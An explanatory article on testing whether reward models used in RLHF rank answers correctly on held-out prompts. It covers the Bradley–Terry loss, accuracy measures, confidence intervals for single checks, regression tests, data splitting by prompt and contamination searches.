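# Testing whether reward models rank answers correctly on new prompts

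## Reward models and the held-out ranking test

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that should predict how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In RLHF, a language model writes answers to many prompts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-liked answers more likely. People cannot judge every answer, so they judge a sample, and a reward model trained on those judgements scores the rest.

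A reward model may rank answers well on the prompts its trainers used and badly on others, and the language model then learns from the bad rankings. A held-out ranking test checks for this failure before RLHF starts. The tester takes prompts that played no part in building the reward model, pairs a better answer with a worse one for each prompt, and counts how often the reward model scores the better answer higher.

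Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer is to blot the stain, rinse it from the back with cold water and soak the shirt in detergent before washing. Another is that stains vary and that prompt, gentle treatment usually helps. The first answer is more specific because it makes concrete, relevant statements that someone could check. Most people would prefer it, and a sound reward model should score it higher even if the model's training data contained nothing about laundry.

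### From human choices to preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a labeller has marked as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which labellers pick one of the two answers and sometimes also grade how strongly they prefer it. Most developers then drop the grade and keep only which answer was preferred, according to Lambert's chapter *Reward Modeling* in a textbook on RLHF. A pair whose answers are almost equally good then counts as much as a pair in which one answer is useless.

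For InstructGPT, the model line that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give thirty-six. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily because they share answers. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting.

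### The Bradley–Terry model

Preference pairs record choices, and a reward model has to output scores. The link between the two is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at strength 1 divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is $e$ raised to a score, then for a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

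$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form. It is the logistic function $\sigma$ applied to the gap between the scores, so it depends only on that gap.

If the detailed answer about the wine stain scores 2.0 and the vague one scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, the probability that a labeller prefers the detailed answer is 1/(1 + 0.22), or about 82 percent.

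Training runs the formula backwards: it looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices probable. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss in the example is 0.20 if the labeller chose the detailed answer and 1.70 if the labeller chose the vague one. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so confident mistakes change the model most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, classifies the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

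The network that computes the score is normally a language model in which trainers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer. The new layer turns the model's final internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number.

The Bradley–Terry model only approximates how people choose. It gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores also reflect any traits that were more common in the answers labellers chose, such as length or a confident tone.

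### What the scores are used for

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model under training (the policy) writes answers and the reward model scores them. The InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels at all. The algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

the average score minus a penalty. The KL divergence in the penalty measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the main reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

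Algorithms differ in how they use scores to update the model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network to estimate what score to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use that network. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

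Best-of-N sampling uses the scores without training. A language model draws N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. If four answers score 0.5, 2.0, 1.1 and −0.3, the user sees the second. Developers also keep these top-scoring answers as data for further training, a practice called rejection sampling.

### Why scores for different prompts need not be comparable

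Add 10 to both scores in the wine example. They become 12.0 and 10.5, the gap is still 1.5 and the probability is still 82 percent. The same holds for any amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The loss depends only on this difference, so training on pairs cannot determine $c(x)$. Two reward models can agree on every pair even if one scores every answer about laundry ten points higher than the other does. Scores of 3.1 for a poem and 2.4 for tax advice therefore do not show that the poem is the better answer. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero, but shifting all scores by the same amount does not change the offsets between prompts.

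For most uses this is harmless. Best-of-N picks the same winner after the shift. GRPO subtracts the group mean, and the constant goes with it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy under the penalised objective does not change either. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and a constant added to $r$ multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every answer to the prompt. Once the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, the factor cancels.

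Testing how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt cannot detect weaknesses in how it compares answers to different prompts, so using it to filter a dataset, for example by keeping the top 30 percent of answers, requires a different test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained matched reward models with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without the term ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better, getting 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3 percent for the version with it. But when each version selected the top 30 percent of answers across 1,123 new prompts, the answers chosen by the version without the term had human ratings 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

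### Scalar, implicit and generative reward models

The model described so far, which uses a linear layer to output a single number, is a scalar reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate scorer, and the trained policy can be used as an implicit reward model. Its score for an answer is $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing answers to the same prompt. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that implicit models often rank unseen answers less accurately than scalar models, even with the same data, loss and starting network. They attribute the gap to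 implicit models relying more on the particular words of an answer. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and the answers, then writes a judgement, often after some reasoning, that either names the better answer or rates each one.

Evidence on how well generative reward models rank answers is mixed. Lambert writes that they tend to trail other reward models on benchmarks. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative model from the same small language model on the same labelled pairs, and found the generative one clearly better at ranking. This comparison is more controlled, although the data included written rationales that only the generative model was built to use. The advantage largely disappeared when they used the two models for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each answer, whereas the generative model compares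 answers.

### Pairwise and best-of-four accuracy

A ranking test can treat all these models alike, because it asks only which answer comes out ahead. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, with a tie counting half:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac{\text{wins}+\tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{pairs}}.$$

With 150 wins, 10 ties and 40 losses on 200 pairs, the accuracy is 155/200, or 77.5 percent, because each tie counts as half a win. Random scoring gives 50 percent on average. Counting ties as half gives the same 50 percent to a model that scores every answer identically, which is appropriate because identical scores give no information about quality.

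Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a win. Lambert and colleagues counted a win only when the chosen answer scored strictly higher, so a tie counts as a loss. The choice matters little for scalar models, whose finely graded scores rarely tie, but it matters a good deal for generative models that rate answers in whole numbers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per answer from each of two commercial models and still found ties in 27 and 36 percent of pairs. If 30 percent of pairs tie, the same model scores 15 percentage points lower when ties count as losses.

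Best-of-four accuracy is a stricter measure. It is the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the one correct answer above all three wrong ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *RewardBench 2*, partly because chance accuracy falls to 25 percent, which leaves more room to distinguish a weak model from a guessing one. They gave generative models that rate answers one at a time partial credit when the correct answer tied for the top score: a half for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie.

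Best-of-four accuracy and pairwise accuracy are not directly comparable. Suppose a model has a best-of-four accuracy of 60 percent, with no ties. On the 60 percent of prompts it gets right, it scores the best answer above all three others, and on the rest it scores the best answer above at most two. Its pairwise accuracy on the same answers can therefore be anywhere from 60 to about 87 percent, so it does not necessarily rank answers worse than a model with a pairwise accuracy of 70 percent.

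### The claim a held-out test is meant to support

A prompt is held out if none of its answers or pairs were used to train or tune the reward model. Accuracy on the training pairs is poor evidence of accuracy on new prompts, because training adjusted the scores to fit those pairs. Held-out accuracy can support the claim that the reward model ranks the better answer first at about a given rate, within a margin of error, over a stated population of prompts and answers. The smallest instance of the test is one correct ranking on one new prompt.

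Three choices fix what the claim means: the prompts, the answer pairs and the labels.

The result of a ranking test applies only to the kinds of use its prompts represent. Among the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6 percent asked for open-ended writing and 12.4 percent were open questions. A test of factual questions, however large, would have covered only a small part of what that model had to score.

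The difficulty of a ranking test depends on its answer pairs. For the factual part of their test, Malik and colleagues collected errors that language models made without being told to, and also instructed models to insert subtle mistakes. Reward models ranked answers less accurately when the errors were uninstructed. The prompts and the rule for "correct" were the same in both cases, so the source of the wrong answers was enough to change the score.

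The labels define which answer is better, so disagreement among labellers limits how accurate a reward model can be. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on others. Accuracy was 72.4 percent on the labellers who had supplied the training data and 69.6 percent on the new ones. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling of several older preference test sets at 60 to 70 percent, also because people disagree. An accuracy of 68 percent may be close to the best attainable on labels like these, but it is a poor result when the labels rest on a verified error in the rejected answer, such as a bug in a program.

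Labels need particular care when a test pairs detailed answers with vague ones. If a tester marks the more detailed answer as chosen in every pair without asking anyone, the test measures whether the reward model's scores rise with detail, not whether they agree with people's preferences. These can differ because a detailed answer may be full of invented details, and a reader who knew they were false would reject it.

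## What one correct ranking on a new prompt shows

Once training ends, developers often try the reward model on a single case. Someone writes a new prompt, a detailed answer and a vague answer, and looks at which answer scores higher. Suppose the prompt is "How do I keep a bunch of fresh basil from wilting?" The detailed answer is:

> Trim the stem ends and stand the bunch in a glass with about 3 cm of water. Keep it on the counter, out of direct sun, and change the water every two days. Don't put it in the fridge, because cold turns the leaves black.

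The vague answer is:

> Fresh herbs can be delicate, so how you store them matters. Keep the basil somewhere suitable and check on it regularly.

The reward model gives the detailed answer 1.7 and the vague answer −0.5, so it ranks the pair correctly.

Similar checks appear in the instructions that come with reward models. Argilla, which makes a data-labelling tool, ends its tutorial *Train a reward model for RLHF* by scoring two answers to "What is Depreciation". The preferred answer scores 7.46 and the other −3.92. The model card for OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2* compares a friendly and an abusive reply to someone just out of jail, and the code prints "True" because the friendly reply scores higher. These examples mainly show users how to run the models, but a reader can easily take them as evidence that the models work.

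### The arithmetic of one success

A model that scored answers at random would rank the basil pair correctly half the time, so one success is weak evidence of accuracy. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how uncertain the model's accuracy still is. It is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. The "exact" version, or Clopper–Pearson interval, captures it in at least 95 percent, whatever the true value is.

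When all $n$ trials succeed, the upper limit of the exact interval is 100 percent. The lower limit is the accuracy at which $n$ straight successes would have only a 2.5 percent chance of happening. A model with accuracy $p$ gets $n$ straight successes with probability $p^n$, so the lower limit solves $p^n=0.025$:

$$p_{\text{lower}}=0.025^{1/n}.$$

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the general form of this formula. For one success in one trial, the interval runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, so one correct ranking does not rule out a model that ranks nearly every pair backwards. The lower limit rises above 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing, after six straight successes, and above 90 percent after 36.

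| Correct rankings in a row | Chance that a guessing model gets them all right | Exact lower limit | Wilson lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2.5% | 21% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 48% | 57% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 69% | 72% |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 83% | 84% |
| 36 | 1 in 69 billion | 90.3% | 90.4% |

The last column uses the Wilson score interval, an approximate method that gives narrower ranges. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either this interval or a Bayesian one for small tests, because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely runs from 16 to 99 percent after one success. The three methods give quite different ranges at this sample size, but the accuracy expected from guessing is well inside all of them.

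Many evaluations calculate the margin of error as $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy over $n$ trials. This formula fails here because one success in one trial makes $\hat p$ equal to 1 and the margin zero, so the result would be reported as "100 percent, plus or minus 0". Bowyer and colleagues point out that the margin is also zero whenever a model gets every item in a test right.

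A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. A reward model that ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as likely to rank a new pair correctly as a model that guesses. If the two models were considered equally likely beforehand, one correct ranking raises the probability of the 90 percent model to 64 percent. Ten correct rankings in a row favour it over guessing by $1.8^{10}$, about 357 to 1, but favour it over a 70 percent model by only about 12 to 1.

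### Why a hand-picked prompt counts for less

These figures assume that the tester drew the prompts at random from the population the claim is about. The basil prompt does not meet this assumption, because the tester made it up. The figures also assume that the outcomes are independent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes this second assumption for both the exact and the Wilson interval.

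People who write a test case for a model tend to make one answer obviously worse. In the OpenAssistant example, the worse reply calls the user "scum". The same model card reports an accuracy of only 69.25 percent on validation pairs from Anthropic's preference data and 61.57 percent on pairs from WebGPT. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the model card of a smaller competitor, lists OpenAssistant's 435-million-parameter DeBERTa model, apparently the same one, at 32.0 on RewardBench 2. Guessing scores about 25. So a reward model can easily pass a check like this and still rank answers poorly when the differences are less obvious.

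The number of prompts the tester tried also matters. Suppose someone keeps writing new prompts until the model ranks the detailed answer higher, and then reports only that prompt. A guessing model has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts, and both it and the 90 percent model will eventually succeed if the tester continues. Since both are certain to produce the reported success, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.8 to 1, and the success is not evidence for either one. A reader who sees only the reported prompt can't tell whether this happened.

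Repeating the check on the same prompt doesn't show how well the model ranks answers on other prompts. A scalar reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a hundred runs add nothing to the first. A generative reward model may rank the pair differently between runs, but repeating the check then measures only its consistency on that pair. Rewording the basil question ten ways is likely to give correlated results, so treating them as ten independent trials would make the interval too narrow.

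### What decided the ranking

Even if the basil result is reliable, it doesn't show why the detailed answer scored higher. That answer is more specific, but it is also more than twice as long (45 words against 21), and length alone could explain its score. It also contains a number, gives direct instructions and warns against a common mistake. The reward model might be responding to any of these features or to several.

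The Argilla check has the same weakness. For readers who haven't labelled any data, the tutorial supplies a dataset in which the human-written answer is always ranked above one from Falcon, a language model. Several of the Falcon answers shown in the tutorial begin by repeating the question, and so does the rejected answer to the depreciation question in the final check. A reward model that had learned only to mark down answers that repeat the question would rank this pair correctly.

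Testing more pairs does not solve the problem if the same surface feature identifies the better answer in every pair. OpenAssistant reports 99.88 percent accuracy on a dataset of synthetic answers, but warns in the model card that some surface pattern probably makes the better answers trivial to spot.

The depreciation pair isn't really new, either. It is the first row of the tutorial's dataset, and the training run uses 80 percent of that dataset, so the pair and its label were probably in the training data. The basil tester avoided this by writing a fresh prompt. But storing herbs is a common subject, so the training data could still contain a near copy of the question.

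### What the score gap means

The gap between the two basil scores is 2.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a 90 percent probability that a labeller would prefer the detailed answer. That probability measures the reward model's reliability only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that labellers agree with about 90 percent of the rankings to which it gives a probability of 90 percent.

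One pair cannot show whether a reward model's confidence is calibrated. Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that accuracy is a property of a set of examples, so checking calibration means grouping many predictions by confidence. When they corrupted some of the words in the answers, the OpenAssistant model's accuracy at first fell faster than its confidence. A wide gap in scores may therefore reflect overconfidence when an answer is unfamiliar.

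Gaps also come in different units in different reward models. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged, but it widens the basil gap to 4.4 and raises the implied probability from 90 to almost 99 percent. Skywork, a developer of open reward models, published scores from two of its models for the same pair of answers to a short arithmetic problem. Both models ranked the correct answer higher:

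| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap | Overall score on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 0.56 | −8.50 | 9.06 | 94.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 13.69 | −9.19 | 22.88 | 93.1 |

The smaller model's score gap is two and a half times as wide as the larger model's, although the smaller model did slightly worse on RewardBench, a much larger ranking test. Training determines only the differences between scores, so the vague basil answer's score of −0.5 does not by itself mean the answer is bad.

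### Faults that a single case can expose

One case is far better at detecting faults that spoil nearly every ranking than at detecting a model that guesses. Suppose a programmer swaps the chosen and rejected answers before training, so a model that would have ranked 90 percent of pairs correctly ranks only 10 percent correctly. One correct ranking favours the sound model over the reversed one by 9 to 1 (0.9/0.1), but over a guessing model by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9/0.5). An easy pair is ideal for detecting such faults because a working model should almost never get it wrong.

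*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes one such reversal, in which a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That error alone would normally have led to gibberish, but the change also flipped the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards the worst content, in this case negative sentiment. Scoring a single pair before the run could have caught the bug if the check used the same code as the training run. A check that loaded the reward model separately could have missed it, because a sign error can be in the code around the model.

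Formatting errors are another good target. Chat models read conversations with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends. A piece of code called a chat template inserts these markers, and a reward model built on a chat model expects them too. Skywork warns that preparing the text in two steps can duplicate the marker for the start of the text, and that a default software setting can significantly degrade the larger model's performance.

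Skywork published the scores along with the code, so users can compare them with their own. This can reveal errors that checking only the ranking would miss. A user who gets 0.1 and −3.0 from the larger model has the right ranking but almost certainly has a problem with the setup.

The basil answers are much too short to show whether long inputs are being cut off. Reward models can process only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The scoring function in the Argilla tutorial cuts its input to 512 tokens, and NVIDIA sets a limit of 4,096 for its Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward model. If two answers are identical up to the cutoff, they get the same score however much they differ afterwards. A tester could check for this by writing two long answers that differ only in their last paragraph and seeing whether the scores differ at all.

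### What one failure shows

If the vague basil answer had scored higher, the claim that the reward model always ranks detailed answers above vague ones would be false, no matter how many other prompts the model ranked correctly. This holds only if readers would agree that the vague answer is worse. If the detailed answer had recommended storing basil in the fridge, the tester's label might be wrong instead.

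One failure is also stronger evidence than one success for telling a good model from a guessing one. The 90 percent model fails a random check with probability 0.1 and the guessing model with probability 0.5, so a failure favours guessing by 5 to 1, and it takes three straight successes to outweigh that.

A single failure is still too little data for a useful estimate of the failure rate. After one failure in one trial, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy runs from 0 to 97.5 percent. Even a model that ranks 95 percent of pairs correctly would fail one in twenty random checks on average, so a developer who rejected every reward model with a known failure would have no models to use.

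If someone tries prompts until the reward model ranks the answers correctly, that success is worthless as evidence of accuracy. A failure found in the same way is still a counterexample, though the search makes it an even worse guide to how often the model fails. Developers can also investigate the failure by shortening the detailed answer, removing the number or rewording the prompt to see which change restores the right order.

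### A fixed set of cases as a regression test

In software engineering, a regression test is a saved case that developers rerun after each change to check whether the change broke anything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this style of testing to language-processing models with a method called CheckList. Testers list the abilities a model needs, write simple cases for each, and save the cases so that other teams can run them on other models.

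CheckList uses three kinds of test, all of which can be applied to reward models. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known right answer, such as the basil pair. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the ranking, such as misspelling "basil" as "bsail" in the user's prompt. The detailed answer should still rank higher. A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, removing the advice about water from the detailed answer should lower its score.

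Simple cases can reveal faults that overall accuracy hides. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. It was right on 91.5 percent of the sentences with negation in a standard validation set, but it failed on 84.8 percent of simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Even a handful of such sentences would reveal a failure this common, if someone thought to write them.

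Much of the work of testing is thinking of the right cases. In a further experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 significant bugs each. Those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates for generating many variants of a case found 6.2. Someone building a test set for reward models could likewise begin with a list that covers practical instructions, explanations, code, medical questions, and questions best answered briefly. Several variants of each case also help, because a model may handle one wording and fail on another.

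For each case, the tester should save the prompt, both answers, the expected order and the scores from the last accepted version. If developers have only rewritten the scoring code or updated a library, the new scores should match the saved ones, apart from tiny numerical differences. If they have retrained the model, the scores may shift for harmless reasons, so only the order needs to match.

Rerunning the whole set is worthwhile even after a narrow change. In an extreme example, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed its preferences in seven others. Testing only the training domain would have missed most of the damage.

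The share of cases that a model passes does not estimate its accuracy, because the testers chose the cases by hand. Commercial sentiment models passed some simple fairness tests in the CheckList experiments, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were not unfair enough to fail them. Once developers add the failed cases to the training data, or keep adjusting the model until it passes, those prompts are no longer held out. Developers can still use them to detect a fault that returns, but they need prompts that nobody has used in this way to estimate accuracy.

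## Choosing test prompts the model has not seen

To estimate a reward model's accuracy, a tester needs many prompts that are new to the model, and a prompt can be new in several ways. Suppose a reward model was trained on English questions sent to a household-advice service, including one about how to descale a kettle. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly in order of how much their prompts differ from that training data.

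| What is new | Example | Claim that high accuracy would support |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer pair | Two more answers to the kettle question | The model ranks new answers to questions from its training data |
| The prompt | "How do I get candle wax off a tablecloth?", from the same service | The model ranks answers to other questions that this service receives |
| The prompt and its style of wording | "wax on tablecloth help" | The rankings do not depend on how the service's users usually phrase things |
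| The topic or task | A question about mortgages, or a request for a cover letter | The rankings carry over to subjects or tasks missing from the training data |
| The language | The wax question in Polish | The rankings carry over to a language with no preference data |

The order is only rough, because a reward model built on a multilingual language model may rank answers to the wax question in Polish more accurately than answers to a mortgage question in English.

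A test that rewords training prompts does not use held-out prompts, because a paraphrase is new only if the original question was new. For example, if "What removes limescale from a kettle?" rewords a training prompt, it is a near copy and counts as contamination. It can show that the model's ranking stays the same when a prompt is reworded, but not that the model can rank answers to a new question correctly. The same is true of a translation of the kettle question.

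A test made up entirely of new prompts may still use the same labelers as the training data, and its answers may come from the same language models. If the answers do come from the same models, accuracy on the test does not show how well the reward model ranks answers from a newer model, which it will have to do if developers upgrade the policy.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible case of this problem. The team used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to select training data written by several Llama models. ArmoRM often rated answers from a model with 8 billion parameters above answers from models with 70 billion. The team suspected that ArmoRM was less reliable on the larger models' answers, and lowered the smaller model's ratings by 0.1 to compensate. However, each Llama model had also written its own prompts, so the ratings don't compare answers to the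 same prompts.

Language models used as judges can also favour answers from particular models. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), researchers trained small "student" models on answers written by larger models, then had the larger models judge the students' answers. The judges tended to prefer answers from their own students.

New labellers test whether the rankings match the preferences of people outside the original group. InstructGPT's reward models were about three percentage points less accurate at predicting new labellers' preferences. A tester should therefore record where each test pair's prompt, answers and label came from, and change one of these at a time where possible. If all three change at once, the tester can't tell which change caused a drop in accuracy.

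### Splitting the data by prompt

The easiest way to get test data is to set aside some of the collected preference pairs before training. All pairs from the same prompt must go in the same set, either training or test.

Suppose labellers ranked four answers to every prompt, which gives six pairs per prompt, and a programmer sends a random 10 percent of all pairs to the test set. The prompt behind a test pair is absent from training only if its other five pairs also went to the test set. The chance of that is

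$$0.1^5=\frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

A dataset with 33,000 prompts, about as many as in InstructGPT's training set, would have 198,000 pairs, about 19,800 of them in the test set. The expected number of test pairs with an unseen prompt is 0.2, so the test set would most likely contain none.

Answers from the test pairs also appear in training. With four ranked answers per prompt and 90 percent of pairs in training, four of the other five pairs for a prompt include one of the two answers in the test pair, so the chance that training included neither answer is only 1 in 10,000. The training pairs can also imply the test pair's label. If answer A beat B and B beat C in training, it follows that A beats C. About 43 percent of the test labels can be inferred this way.

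These leaks matter because reward models memorise easily. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in one pass over shuffled pairs because an answer ranked among nine appears in eight pairs, so the pass could update the model on it eight times. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data, and attributes this to memorisation.

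*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows how much overlap between training and test data can inflate accuracy. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, to predict which of two replies people preferred. Each pair of replies supplied two rows of data, one the negation of the other. When the researchers split the rows at random, the negations of some training rows ended up in the test set, and the probe scored 84.5 percent. When they split the data by pair, it scored 61.5 percent, even though they had also fixed a truncation error that had lowered accuracy.

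Leakage can also lower a score. A second probe in the same work judged one reply at a time. For 74 percent of the test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training data. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, and the probe tended to give the test reply the other reply's label, which was wrong.

A simple way to split the data by prompt is to use a hash, a function that always turns the same text into the same random-looking number. If the tester puts every prompt whose hash ends in 7 in the test set, along with all of its pairs, the test set will hold about a tenth of the prompts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends this over a random shuffle with a fixed seed, which reassigns prompts without warning when the dataset grows.

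Sometimes the data should be split by a unit larger than a prompt, such as a user or a document, because one person may ask ten versions of the same question and one document may be the source of dozens of prompts. The InstructGPT team split its data by user, so nobody whose prompts were in the training set also appeared in the test set. Whichever unit is used, the tester should check that no unit appears in both sets.

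### Searching for copies of the test prompts

Developers often combine many preference datasets that share sources, so even if one dataset is split cleanly, copies of its test prompts may appear in another. A contamination check compares the test prompts with all the training prompts, usually starting with strict methods that take little compute and moving to flexible ones that take more.

The first step is exact matching. The tester converts every prompt to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and looks for identical results. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) does this by comparing hashes, which is fast even for millions of prompts. Exact matching can find many repeated prompts. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), which compares training objectives for reward models, reserved 24,806 pairs for a final test. Dropping every pair whose prompt also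 occurred elsewhere in the data removed 9 percent of them, leaving 22,561. Most of the reserved pairs came from two versions of the same public dataset.

The second step looks for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words, that a test prompt shares with the training data. This finds copies with a changed opening or an added sentence. A small *n* flags many stock phrases. In *SRPO* (2026), an 8-gram search flagged three problems in a mathematics benchmark, but the matches were common phrases such as "find the value of x such that". A large *n* misses short prompts. "How do I keep a bunch of fresh basil from wilting?" has eleven words, so a 13-gram search cannot find even an exact copy. *IronLLM* (2026) uses 5-grams but gives more weight to rare ones, which reduces the influence of stock phrases.

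The third step compares meanings. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical. This comparison can match "keep basil from wilting" with "make cut herbs last longer", which share no words. It also matches prompts that share only a subject or style, so pairs with high similarity need a further check. *IronLLM* sends pairs with a similarity above 0.8 to a language model judge, and then to people.

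In the last two steps, the judge reads both prompts and decides whether they pose the same question, and then human reviewers check its decisions. The reviewers start with borderline cases and should also read a sample of the prompts the judge cleared.

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large set of machine-translated training text, warns that translated test items can escape text-overlap checks and still inflate scores. A tester who writes Polish prompts to test a new language should therefore also compare English translations of those prompts with the training data.

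### Two worked procedures

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned a collection of 40 million preference pairs mainly by matching n-grams. They removed every training example that shared a 13-gram with the opening prompt of any item in their evaluation benchmarks. Manual inspection showed that about 23 percent of the examples flagged in this round were false positives.

They then ran a wider search for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, covering both answers as well as the prompt, and used a large language model to screen out false positives. None of the newly flagged examples proved to be real contamination. This is good evidence that few verbatim copies remained, but weaker evidence about paraphrases and translations, because both searches relied on shared runs of words.

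A false positive does little harm when developers have millions of training pairs and can discard some. It matters more when the reward model is already trained and the tester can only remove test prompts. Dropping every flagged prompt would then remove commonly worded questions and leave the test with unusual ones, so manual review is more important.

NVIDIA describes a broader procedure in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October. The company used it to compare the data for the later training stages of two language models with 30 benchmarks, but it would work equally well for a reward model's prompts. It has four stages:

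1. Reduce each training example to its problem statement, and strip out template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. Compare the statement with every benchmark question by shared 8-grams and 13-grams and by embedding similarity. Embeddings are computed on short overlapping chunks, so a question buried in a long text can still match. For each question, keep about 20 of the closest examples.
3. Give each shortlisted pair above a minimum similarity to a judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The judge labels the pair as a direct copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method, a mere overlap in style or no contamination, and rates the severity from 0 to 4.
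4. Remove the training example if the judge finds contamination with a severity of 3 or 4.

The procedure removed 20,671 examples, around 0.09 percent of the training data. These examples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6 percent of the total. A very small share of the training data can therefore overlap with a noticeable part of a test.

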